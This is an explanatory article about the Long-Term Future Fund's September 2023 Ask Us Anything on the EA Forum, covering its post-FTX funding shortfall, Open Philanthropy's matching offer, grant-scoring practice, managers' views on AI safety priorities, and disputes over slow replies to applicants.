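# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 Ask Us Anything on the EA Forum

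## The fund and its shortage of money in August 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled donation fund that made small grants to people and projects trying to reduce catastrophic risks, mostly from artificial intelligence. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Its name comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Anyone could donate or apply for a grant, and a handful of mostly part-time fund managers chose the recipients.

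On 30 August 2023 the fund opened an "Ask Us Anything", a public question session, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) posted the invitation, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, under nine names. Seven of the nine answered questions, mostly between 4 and 8 September. Linch is Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who had recently moved to nearly full-time work for EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation. Calebp is Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds. Zhang asked for donations twice in the invitation.

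The session was part of a planned fundraising drive. In July a fund manager told potential donors in the Forum's *Open Thread* (2023) to wait for a batch of posts due in August. The drive came before the Forum's own Giving Season, a series of donation events in November and December. The Giving Season organisers announced those events on 23 October in *EA Forum: plans for Giving Season 2023*, where they presented one of the fund's August posts as a model for other charities.

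### How the fund worked

The fund started in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). EA Funds ran it alongside three other funds, for animal welfare, global health, and the "infrastructure" of effective altruism itself. EA Funds had begun inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and separated from it in 2020, though both still belonged to the same legal parent, Effective Ventures.

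Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, described its recent history in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), as she announced that she was leaving. When she joined in June 2020, five managers ran three application rounds a year and gave away about $1.35M annually. She became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with an always-open application form. The fund made 34 grants worth $1.3M in 2020 and 263 worth $9.1M in the twelve months to March 2023.

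The fund remained short of staff. Managers typically gave it three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs, and for most of this time Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Managers also kept leaving. Of the five who had answered questions at the fund's previous session, in December 2020, only Bergal and Oliver Habryka remained. Bergal thought the open form had brought in good applicants whom other funders missed but had also made the work harder for a part-time team, and replies had slowed.

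To judge the appeal, donors also needed to consider the marginal grant, which is the grant that the next dollar would pay for. Managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score cleared a threshold, the funding bar. Since the best applications get money first, an extra dollar funds something near the bar, which is worse than the average grant and much worse than the grants highlighted in a fundraising post. In August the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) put the bar at 2.9. It had been 2.5 from November 2022 to July 2023, and 2.0 before that. More donations would lower the bar again. Zhang and Parikh, who wrote the post, told readers to give to another organisation if they thought its marginal work was better.

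### Why the money ran short

The shortage began when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker funded by FTX's founders, shut down with it. People who had lost this funding applied to the LTFF instead, and organisations that had lost it sought money from the LTFF's donors. Crypto and technology shares had also had a bad year, and Parikh suspected that this had left the LTFF with fewer regular donors. Applications had risen to 90 a month, from 69 in 2022.

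The other change was that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field (since renamed Coefficient Giving), stopped giving the fund fixed grants. It instead offered to match other donors' gifts for six months, giving $2 for every $1, up to $3.5M. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), the appeal published the day before the question session. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its recent grants, put the share at about 45%.

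The shortage seems to have come from a fall in other donations rather than from Open Philanthropy's withdrawal. Zhang and Parikh put the donations to the fund in 2022 at $7.4M. If that total includes Open Philanthropy's share, as their wording suggests, the share was roughly $3M for the year, or $1.5M per half-year. Open Philanthropy's match on the donations that Parikh expected anyway would have been nearly the same, at $1.4M over six months. Individuals and other institutions together gave about $2.2M per half-year in 2022, compared with the $0.7M now expected from individuals.

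The fund had spent about $1M a month through the spring and had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, Bergal and colleagues reported. Because money was short, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had already met its bar for funding. Some applicants learned of this only from the report. One, who had applied at the end of April, wrote in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that they had sent two emails and received no answer. A fund representative apologised.

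A commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a 2023 post about the wider field, questioned the shortage, noting that the fund's statistics page showed $2M in the bank. At the fund's usual rate of spending, $2M would have lasted two months.

### The separation from Open Philanthropy

The match was part of a deliberate separation between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. In an EA Funds update on 2 August, Parikh explained that the two organisations had become closely linked. Bergal chaired the LTFF and Max Daniel chaired the infrastructure fund while both worked at Open Philanthropy, where they reported to Claire Zabel. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK and met Parikh regularly to give advice. Open Philanthropy had paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds over the past year.

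Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the split early in 2023, and Parikh welcomed it. Parikh expected small projects to depend less on a single funder, and thought people might criticise Open Philanthropy more freely if they could get grants elsewhere. EA Funds could also back work that Open Philanthropy found unpromising, and a scandal at one organisation would do less harm to the other. Parikh's most telling reason was that several fund managers had argued for giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight in their decisions than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary.

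Zabel explained in the same post that Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to guard against its own blind spots, but also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. She warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. It was meant to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had evaluated the funds and liked them, so it excluded the very largest donors, whose money would only have created a new dependence. Zabel also said that any unused matching money would probably go to Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants, so a donor who triggered the match was likely moving money from one longtermist grantmaker to another.

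### The size of the gap

Linch and calebp wrote that the fund thought it could spend $1M a month on good grants, or $6M over six months. Its share of EA Funds' running costs added $0.2M, for a total of $6.2M. Based on past donations, Parikh expected about $0.7M from individual donors without any special effort, which the match would turn into $2.1M. That left a shortfall of $4.1M.

Closing the $4.1M gap would take another $2M from donors, because Open Philanthropy's 2:1 match was capped at $3.5M. The $0.7M already expected from donors would use $1.4M of the match, leaving $2.1M. The next $1.05M from donors would draw the rest, and the final $0.95M would be unmatched.

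Parikh's update of 2 August had given a smaller gap, $3.84M. It left out the running costs and assumed slightly higher donations:

| Over six months | 2 August | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $6.0M | $6.0M |
| Running costs | not counted | $0.2M |
| Expected donations | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| The same, after matching | $2.16M | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations requested | $1.27M | $2.0M |

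The last row differs for another reason. The $1.27M in the earlier post is about a third of $3.84M, which is correct only if the match has no limit. Total donations of $1.99M would have required almost $4M from Open Philanthropy, half a million more than it had offered. With that limit, donors would have had to give about $1.78M.

The fund's managers did not all sound equally sure that it needed the full sum. Habryka, who ran the company behind the discussion site LessWrong, made the strongest case for giving at once. He called the next $1.3M, of which donors needed to give only $430,000 before matching, among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the waiting applicants had just come through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) with mentors. They wanted to continue research they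 had begun there and could not wait long. But Habryka was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2M. He also had reservations about the fund's future, and for that reason had not been fundraising publicly. Lawrence Chan, a newly recruited manager, was less guarded. After reviewing a batch of AI safety applications, Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2M to $3M.

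### Money now or money later

A reader asked under the appeal how much more a donation was worth now than in a few months. Parikh guessed, mostly on a gut impression, that $100 now was about as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, once the match had ended. Oddly, these figures imply a smaller premium for the longer wait. The match turns $100 into $300, so $350 without a match is a premium of only 17% for waiting six months, compared with 40% for waiting three months with the match still running.

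Tyler Maule, a donor, did not believe the 40%. It works out at 160% a year even before compounding, and Maule thought that if it were real, somebody would already be acting on it, for example by taking out a loan. Maule also asked which grantees would take $10,000 today over $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth, one of the fund's guest managers, replied that the first step towards acting on it was to warn donors, which the fund was doing. He thought the question about grantees missed the point, because extra money would usually pay for more grants rather than bigger ones, and the grants going unfunded in August might be better than those at the margin in December.

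That is a good answer to Maule's first objection. Maule also asked why the fund couldn't pay half of each grant now and the rest when the big donors turned up, since most of the grants on its list were stipends for six to twelve months. Eth had already said that delayed payments would cause many problems, but hadn't listed them. Presumably one is that a researcher with three months' money would spend part of that time looking for a job, though this seems unlikely to reduce a grant's value by as much as 40%.

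Maule also offered to donate at once if the fund would send 120% of the sum to the animal welfare fund in December. Zhang thanked Maule and kept the offer in reserve in case the shortage was still severe on 20 September and nobody had made a cheaper one. Maule's price for early money was half of Parikh's guess. Zhang's own estimate had been higher than Parikh's, since without a public appeal Zhang would have preferred an extra $10,000 immediately to $20,000 in December. But the appeal was public, and each donor's speed would matter less as more people answered it.

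### Why Open Philanthropy did not pay for the grants itself

The first question in Linch and colleagues' thread was about the weak point of the appeal. An anonymous reader asked why Open Philanthropy was not funding these grants if they were some of the best a manager had ever seen. The fund's own chair worked at Open Philanthropy, so it almost certainly knew about them.

Habryka thought differences of opinion played some part, since he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's choices, but that the main reason was staffing. He estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, while the Open Philanthropy team most likely to take over those grants made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. (He first gave that team's figures as 50 to 100 grants and three or four people, but corrected them after Zhang objected.) He thought that if the fund's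 applicants went to Open Philanthropy instead, most would wait for months or get a quick note suggesting that they try the LTFF.

Speaking for herself and not for her employer, Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Habryka's favourites were probably technical AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy had no open call for those, though it found some to fund by other means, and only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. She argued that a project was not necessarily poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Parikh said Bergal's double role had helped less than one might think. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit itself to evaluating every project the fund could not afford. The fund and Open Philanthropy were working on a way to share applications that would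 let Open Philanthropy look at some of them without obliging it to.

These answers explain why individual applicants did not get Open Philanthropy's money, but not why the LTFF didn't, since one large grant to the fund would have taken very little staff time. Habryka said such a grant was the only realistic way for Open Philanthropy to fill the need. The official reason for not making one was independence.

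Michael St Jules, commenting under the appeal, suggested a less flattering reason, which was that the LTFF might no longer clear the funding bar Open Philanthropy had raised after FTX. In that case the match would have been a final grant, like the large one Open Philanthropy made when it stopped funding criminal justice reform. Karnofsky (2023) had confirmed the higher bar in January, reporting in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months, measured in dollars, would still qualify. Parikh countered that Open Philanthropy had given the fund large grants before and was now paying to encourage other donors. St Jules was not persuaded, because Open Philanthropy also planned to give less in future.

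Zabel's refusal to endorse the funds fits St Jules's reading and the official one equally well. Open Philanthropy offered up to $3.5M in six months, apparently more than it had given the fund in all of 2022, which would be a lot to spend on something it thought was below the bar. Even so, neither Bergal nor Parikh could say on Open Philanthropy's behalf that St Jules was wrong.

The disagreement mattered to donors because it affected how much the match was worth. Suppose a dollar left with Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. A donor who gives the LTFF $1 also moves $2 there from Open Philanthropy, so the gift does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) unmatched dollars to the LTFF. Zhang calculated that the donor's dollar counts for $1.20 if Open Philanthropy's dollars are 90% as good, and $2.80 if they are 10% as good. Donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement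 therefore had little reason to be excited by the match.

### Looking for new donors

To be independent, the fund had to raise money from other donors, and it had barely tried. In the comments on its August update, EA Funds estimated that it spent roughly 100 times as much effort on evaluating grants as on fundraising. Until recently, it had not even offered to talk to its largest donors.

A LessWrong reader asked whether the fund would now approach rich individuals, companies or governments. Zhang replied on 8 September that it would approach individuals. The fund would offer conversations to its biggest past donors, and it hoped to seek out wealthy people who had voiced worries about AI but had never donated to address them. Zhang did not know whether the team had the skills for this. The fund had no plans to approach governments, companies or large foundations other than Open Philanthropy.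 Zhang thought a fund that passes money on to others was an odd thing for governments and foundations to support, and that research organisations with a simpler story would do better with them.

Companies looked more promising, but Zhang was wary of them for other reasons. One argument for taking money from Microsoft or OpenAI was that it would do more good spent on safety than on making AI more capable. But the donation might let a company pass itself off as responsible, and the fund might find in a few years that the association had done more harm than the money had done good. Zhang saw one advantage in the fund's neglect of its donors. Managers could not tailor their decisions to please donors if they did not know what the donors wanted or, in some cases, who they were.

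Ties to AI companies were already costing the fund money. A LessWrong user called sapphire had written that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety was a front for building more capable AI. Sapphire gave several reasons, including that several people named in the appeal had links to Anthropic.

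## How the managers chose grants and what they wanted to fund in AI safety

Each application went first to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score. Other managers could also score it. When a reader asked how many people rated each application, Zhang said two or three, and Eth added that the number rose for large grants and those close to the funding bar. Habryka, however, wrote that in the vast majority of cases a single manager evaluated the grant and the chair then gave it a sanity check, because the managers had been too overwhelmed in recent months to discuss much. The two accounts agree if the chair counts as the second rater, but a sanity check is much less thorough than a separate evaluation.

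Zero on the scale meant that a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant that it would do active harm. Managers used the bottom half of the scale differently. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's August post on marginal grants, one manager described giving a low positive score to projects that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change it if others felt strongly. This difference could decide a grant. With three raters and a bar of 2.9, if one rater gives +1, the other two must average more than 3.85. If one gives −1, the other two must average more than 4.85, and if one gives −2, the application fails even if both others give the maximum score of 5.

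### What more money would buy

For the August post, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each spending range, and Zhang combined them into fictional but representative grants.

With a budget of $1M for six months, the Long-Term Future Fund might pay $7,500 to help a physics doctoral student move into AI safety. It might also pay $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. With $5M, it could add $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations for nine months, and $15,000 to translate the "Most Important Century" blog posts into Spanish.

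The difference in quality between these tiers is hard to see, partly because the descriptions leave out most of what managers knew about the applicants. The difference is clearer at $7.5M, where one fictional grant is $85,000 for a computer scientist to start on a new research topic after an earlier grant had produced little. Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants funding for six to twelve months to explore a project that their mentor likes but the managers don't. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell a bit below the 2.5 bar and just above the old bar of 2.0.

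The ranking behind the tiers was rough because managers scored carefully only near the bar, to judge whether a grant belonged above it. The order of the very best applications therefore meant little. A commenter pointed out that Parikh and Zhang had given every grant the same chance of selection, whatever its size. Most of the fund's grants fell between $2,000 and $169,000, so a few random draws could easily mislead donors about where most of the money went.

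### Projects that other funders had turned down

Careful scoring protects donors only from faults that the managers can see. Zhang wrote about faults they cannot see in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023). If a project is well known in the movement and still has no money, there is a fair chance that other grantmakers have looked at it and said no, sometimes for reasons they cannot make public. The result is adverse selection, in which the projects left for a new donor are worse than they look.

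Zhang gave anonymised examples. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant and produced no results and no explanation. Zhang's inquiries into rumours about applicants sometimes turned up serious problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Perhaps the most common reason on the list was that the fund had paid for the applicant's earlier work and found it mediocre. Several donors told another manager that they had backed projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, only more slowly, but the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

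The fund seldom published its reasons because some of the information was confidential, writing it up took time, and public criticism of an applicant could look like bullying and put others off applying. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has run his own grants programme, suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask each other about applicants, and Zhang replied that the fund was working on one. A commenter called Yellow objected that a private channel had the same problems as publication, because rumours would still spread and the applicant would have no chance to answer them.

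Zhang's list also included a case of too much caution, in which none of his worries about an applicant came true. He had been looking into some minor warning signs when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks.

Austin, who worked at Manifund, a newer grantmaker, doubted that screening out harmful projects deserved much effort. Austin compared longtermist grants to early investments in start-ups, where missing one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures. Suppose that of 100 projects one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest nothing. Funding them all yields +600, so it would be foolish to risk losing the one success by screening too hard. But if two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding them all yields −1,000. Austin thought the first case was closer to reality. Jeff Kaufman replied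 that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad longtermist grant can do wider damage, for instance by paying someone combative and unconvincing to do outreach.

How much a rejection should worry the next donor depends on the reason for it. Niki Kotsenko, another commenter on Linch's post, noted that a rejection is not a bad sign if the grantmaker simply ran out of money. By that reasoning, donors could learn less than usual from the LTFF's rejections in August 2023, when the fund was holding back grants it would have made in July. In the question session, a reader asked the fund to publish these grants with their scores. Parikh asked whether an anonymised description would do and gave a fictional example. The reader wanted real projects that donors could fund directly, and Parikh did not reply.

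### Where the managers disagreed

Habryka guessed that the managers disagreed most about grants that could damage the fund's reputation and grants for work meant to help people think and reason better, rather than solve a technical problem directly. Eth also saw more disagreement about grants with an indirect path to impact, such as those for outreach, forecasting and some governance work.

Zhang's hard cases included applicants who showed both great promise and warning signs, and research that looked exciting to one manager and useless to another. Sometimes one manager believed a project could save the world and the rest did not. Sometimes no manager believed this, but the applicant had a good record or strong endorsements, and managers disagreed about how much that should count. Averaging scores makes it harder to fund a project that only one manager strongly supports. For example, a 5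 from one manager and a 1 from each of two others average 2.3, which would have met the funding threshold before November 2022 but not after.

Unusually high stipends caused another kind of dispute, and Zhang gave graduate students as an example. The fund's normal policy was to pay 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere. A hypothetical student who could earn $200,000 at a technology company would get $140,000, several times a typical doctoral stipend. That would be expensive and would break with academic custom, under which students accept low pay partly in return for prestige and the prospect of a professorship. But most of the fund's academic grantees did not particularly want to be professors. They had gone to graduate school because it was one of the few places with good technical mentors for AI safety. Paying them the academic rate would leave them worse off than grantees outside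 universities whose work might matter less.

Zhang did not resolve the question, and the managers did not agree on which principle should settle it. They could aim for the most good per dollar, fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice by grantee and fund, or respect for each field's customs. Choosing academia as the benchmark would not settle the question either. A commenter on the fund's April grant report noted that academics can often earn extra money as consultants, so an estimate of their alternative income would have to include that.

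### Biosecurity and the turn to alignment

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked the managers which past grants they disagreed with. Eth thought the fund had made too many biosecurity grants and had not prioritized AI enough. Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from before the FTX collapse, when money was plentiful and funding biosecurity was more reasonable. Parikh thought the fund should probably still support outstanding biosecurity work. Eth accepted the point about timing but noted that he still scored such grants lower than his colleagues did.

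Neither Eth nor Parikh named a grant. Parikh said that criticising specific applications in public might look like "punching down" and make applying riskier than people had reason to expect. This is fair to grantees, but it left donors unable to judge which manager was right.

By September, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was so short of money that it had decided to give nearly all of what it had to alignment grants. Zhang mentioned this recent decision in the question session and said that nobody had objected. The fund was also poorly placed to judge biosecurity applications because it had no technical expert in the field, as EA Funds acknowledged in its August appeal. An applicant later complained, in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, of finding no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity, although the fund's website still welcomed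 such applications.

Within AI safety, the managers named several kinds of work they wanted to see more of:

- Chan wanted well-thought-out projects in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that control AI), and community building that strengthened the existing community instead of recruiting en masse.
- Eth wanted ways into alignment research that did not lead through effective altruism or the closely related rationality community, which put some academics off.
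- Zhang wanted more applicants from outside Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, and more clear explanations of the alignment problem and of the best work on it.
- Parikh hoped for applications on digital sentience, the question of whether software could have experiences that matter morally.

Langosco was less hopeful about governance research than Chan. He would fund promising projects but did not see many easy gains there.

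### Alignment research or a moratorium

Greg Colbourn, a donor, thought the fund had its priorities wrong. He argued in the thread that there was no longer enough time for alignment research to produce results. He wanted the community to put most of its resources into gaining time through a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

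Colbourn first asked the managers how soon they expected AGI and how likely it was to end in disaster. Only Eth gave figures, as a personal view. He put the chance of doom at about 30% and his median date for AGI about 15 years away, around 2038, with a 10% chance that it would arrive in under 10 years. Many of the futures he did not count as doom were still poor, such as one in which AI takes most of the reachable universe for its own purposes and leaves humanity the Milky Way. Colbourn doubted that an AI that powerful would leave people nearly that much.

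Colbourn asked Eth to keep that 10% in mind when making grants. Eth answered that moving the 10% date by a few years probably wouldn't change the fund's decisions. Colbourn thought it would matter a great deal if the date moved to 2023 or 2024. When Zhang asked for specific mistakes, Colbourn listed organisations he thought the fund should support, most of them founded that year, including PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's guest managers, ran the Center for AI Policy.

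Chan was the manager most sympathetic to projects that bought time for alignment research. Chan had moved from technical alignment to governance work, wanted to fund such projects, and had already done so through another grants programme, Lightspeed Grants. But the LTFF did little to seek out projects, so what it could fund depended on who applied. Parikh was unsure whether such work would do more good than harm. One danger was an "overhang", in which computing power could build up during a pause and developers could then advance rapidly when it ended. Parikh thought that plans which avoided this were unlikely to succeed, but also that few of the other managers shared these views.

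Colbourn replied that a moratorium should last until the world agreed that more powerful models were safe, and that a taboo could help to enforce it, as one does for human cloning. A pause of that kind would avoid the sudden leap, but it would be much harder to bring about than a short one, which was Parikh's other objection. Zhang believed that the law might also prevent the fund, as part of a charity, from paying for political work on legislation.

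Some grants related to both alignment and governance. From September 2023, the fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, for technical safety research meant to support AI governance. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on that period lists his excellent grades and experience with difficult alignment research among the reasons for the grant.

### Whether safety funding speeds up AI

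When Colbourn asked about funding a slowdown, he also cited the worry that the fund's work might help make AI more capable. Sapphire, the LessWrong user who had withheld a large donation, suspected that AI safety was a front for making AI more capable. Several managers replied on LessWrong, under EA Funds' copy of the appeal.

Zhang wrote that he could not convince sapphire that donations were definitely good for the world, because that would not be true. He doubted that any longtermist action could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well. He also thought the movement had very likely helped cause some of the most harmful advances in AI. One example was DeepMind, whose founders were worried about AI safety and met their first funder through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

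Zhang explained why he did not trust many uncertain grants to average out to a good result. If 100 independent grants of equal importance each had a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the good ones would outnumber the bad about 97% of the time. But one terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones, and the grants relied on shared assumptions, so they could fail together. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of a good overall result would fall back to 60%. A 60% chance can still be worth taking if the likely gains are as large as the likely losses.

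Chan, who worked on safety standards for AI companies at ARC Evals, gave a more direct defence, arguing that when people from the safety community had advanced AI capabilities, they had nearly always meant to. GPT-3, for instance, was not a by-product of alignment research. The main exception was early applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped make chatbots commercially viable. Chan guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that contributes by accident. If so, safety research should help safety far more than it helps capabilities.

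This answers the charge that safety research also advances capabilities, but Zhang's example of DeepMind was about people, and a fund that trains people and introduces them to each other cannot control what they build later. Chan replied that some researchers were applying to join capabilities teams at the AI company Anthropic because they wanted secure work close to safety and could find nothing else, so a shortage of grants was probably sending more people there. Zhang had a similar worry about rejected applicants, and in the question session he begged them not to work on capabilities at a leading lab. Another manager told Chan that his argument would be weaker if the fund had more money, because the fund would then support more beginners, who might well end up at the labs anyway.

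Habryka shared much of sapphire's concern. He thought it unlikely that AI safety was simply a front, but more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and were using it to build their own influence. He tried to counteract this in his own evaluations but could offer little other reassurance. By then he did only a small share of the fund's evaluations.

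### What a researcher is worth

A reader called porby asked the managers how much extra money the field would have to receive in 2028 for that to be better than one more full-time safety researcher starting now.

Eth started with the cost of a researcher only just worth funding, about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, roughly the long-run return on American shares after inflation, paying that sum every year forever is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.10, or $1M, in 2023. After five years of growth at 10%, this becomes $1M × 1.1⁵, or $1.6M, in 2028. Allowing for error, he valued such a researcher at $1M to $2M in 2028 money.

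Eth pointed out that nobody works forever, but accounting for this changes the value little. A 30-year career is worth $100,000 × (1 − 1.1⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.10, which is about $0.94M now or $1.5M in 2028. Even if AI ended the career after 15 years, at Eth's median date for AGI, the figures would be $0.76M and $1.2M. The discount rate matters more, since at 5% the payments in perpetuity would be worth $2M now and about $2.6M in 2028.

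A harder problem is that this calculation measures a researcher's cost, which equals the value of the research only for someone right at the funding bar. Eth acknowledged in a footnote that the net gain from such a person is close to zero if the field also has to pay their salary. He had to guess the value of better researchers, and thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much and a rare few a hundred times as much.

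Langosco gave only a "wild guess", with a 90% range of $500,000 to $10M depending on the researcher. Eth's basic figure is well within that range, but his estimate for stronger researchers, $10M to $20M, begins at the top of it.

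## The dispute over slow replies, and how the fund compared itself with others

Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed some of the fund's early grants two years before, asked how long applicants waited for a funding decision and what the managers were doing about the delay. Zhang answered that the median wait was about a month and the average about two, and called this "obviously very bad".

Bergal's reflections, published a month earlier, gave similar figures. The median wait was 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. If both figures described the same applications, the faster half waited at most 29 days each, so the slower half must have waited at least 79 days on average. The long waits could also have fallen on fewer people. If nine applicants in ten averaged 29 days, the remaining tenth would have averaged 279. This is closer to Bergal's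 description, which was that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time and that the mean was unstable. Esben Kran asked under both posts for the full distribution, and for separate figures for successful applications, since many of the rest were presumably quick rejections, but got no reply.

The shortage of money made the waits longer. Managers were looking for other funders to cover the grants they had put on hold, and Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of answering applicants. Eth thought borderline decisions now mattered more, so managers spent longer on each one.

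### The eight-week promise

Ryan Carey, another reader, thought Zhang's figures showed a severe malfunction. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. The two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, so the hard ones must have taken longer. Carey understood that people whose eight weeks had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was going on. He wanted the fund to publish its real reply times and to give applicants a new date when it missed the old one. He accepted that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy and the LTFF should probably get some money for the time being. But if the fund couldn't manage the basics, he thought people should look elsewhere for that alternative.

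Zhang called this "very fair", apologised for the website, and suggested that donors reading the exchange might prefer Manifund, which he thought was faster. He said people had been talking about replacing the LTFF with another organisation since he joined in early 2022. He had since grown more pessimistic about replacements, which was one reason he decided to work on the fund nearly full-time.

Parikh didn't think it was fair at all. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, which he considered the only other funders in the movement with more than a year's record. He did not see how Carey could know the LTFF was slower than average. Between January 2022 and April 2023, its mostly part-time managers had evaluated over 1,000 applications and recommended more than 300 grants, worth about $13M. Parikh agreed that the fund should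 give applicants more accurate dates, but doubted this would have raised its impact by more than 10%.

Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of traditional nonprofit fundraising, supported Parikh. Rowe guessed that a funder replying in two months was faster than 80% of foundations and other institutional funders, and one replying in a month was faster than 95%. Three to six months was more typical, and most academic grants almost certainly took longer than two months. In Rowe's experience, EA Funds was the quickest, on average, of the funders Parikh had named.

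These comparisons are a good answer to the charge that the fund was unusually slow, but Carey's main complaint was that it had set its own deadline and kept missing it. A foundation that takes six months and says so at least lets applicants plan. Rowe also wondered whether traditional foundations were the right comparison. They may not be, because they mostly fund organisations, while many LTFF applicants were individuals waiting to hear whether they would have an income.

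Carey replied to Parikh that running a large, open programme with part-time staff was impressive, but people would judge a grantmaker harshly if it struggled with its basic service. He also remembered the LTFF being quick in the past. Bergal agreed that leaving the eight-week promise on the form was "real bad".

### Did applications grow fivefold?

Habryka instead defended the fund by saying that its grant volume had grown about fivefold over the previous one to two years, especially in the eight months since FTX collapsed. He thought the fund would have been doing very well on the basics without that growth, and that it was unfair to judge it in the middle of such a shock.

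Bergal's figures allow a check:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | 4.2 times |
| Grants | 34 | 263 | 7.7 times |
| Money granted | $1.3M | $9.1M | 7 times |

Habryka's fivefold figure is about right for the growth in applications, and too low if he meant grants, but most of the growth in applications came before the FTX collapse had any effect. The fund received about 18 applications a month in 2020, 69 in 2022 and 90 by the summer of 2023, an increase of only about 30% after 2022. Bergal blamed herself for much of the growth because she had opened applications all year round. She agreed with Habryka that the collapse had made matters worse, partly because each decision became harder as other funding disappeared.

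The fund was also approving a larger share of applications, 30% compared with 16% in 2020. Grants presumably take more work than rejections, so the managers' workload probably grew faster than the number of applications.

Carey conceded that a temporary fivefold rise could do real damage. Another commenter, Rebecca, argued that a temporary rise would last a couple of months, not eight months to two years, and that the fund should at some point have adapted its systems, for example by automating deadline reminders. She also doubted that demand would fall back, given the growing interest in AI safety.

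Zhang replied that the fund already had automatic reminders. Part of the trouble, he said, was that once a manager or the team as a whole had ignored one deadline, it was easier to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for other people's deadlines. This was one of the fund's top four priorities, though not the first. Zhang admitted that he had often felt he "didn't have it together on a basic level", and that he and Parikh had never settled whether to judge this against other funders or by their own sense of how badly things had gone.

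Rebecca had the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, at least on the timing.

 8 months of crisis does not explain a system that had been filling up since 2021.

### Part-time managers and a departing chair

Bergal thought the deeper problem was the fund's structure. The managers all had other work and none of them formally answered to anyone, so she could not count on people, herself included, to keep regular hours or track deadlines. Under the old system of rounds, they could set aside a few busy weeks three times a year, but the open form brought deadlines continuously.

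Much of the extra work fell on the chair, Bergal, who assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked decisions that only one manager had made. New managers needed the most checking, so every departure added to her work. Discussion between managers had also mostly stopped, and she said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The fund hoped to double its staff so that it could reply faster. But specialists in alignment mostly wanted to continue their research, and Bergal was not convinced that they should work for the fund instead, so she was not good at recruiting them. Hiring weaker candidates had not helped either, because she couldn't tell from their summaries of applications whether they had missed something, and she ended up reading the full applications herself.

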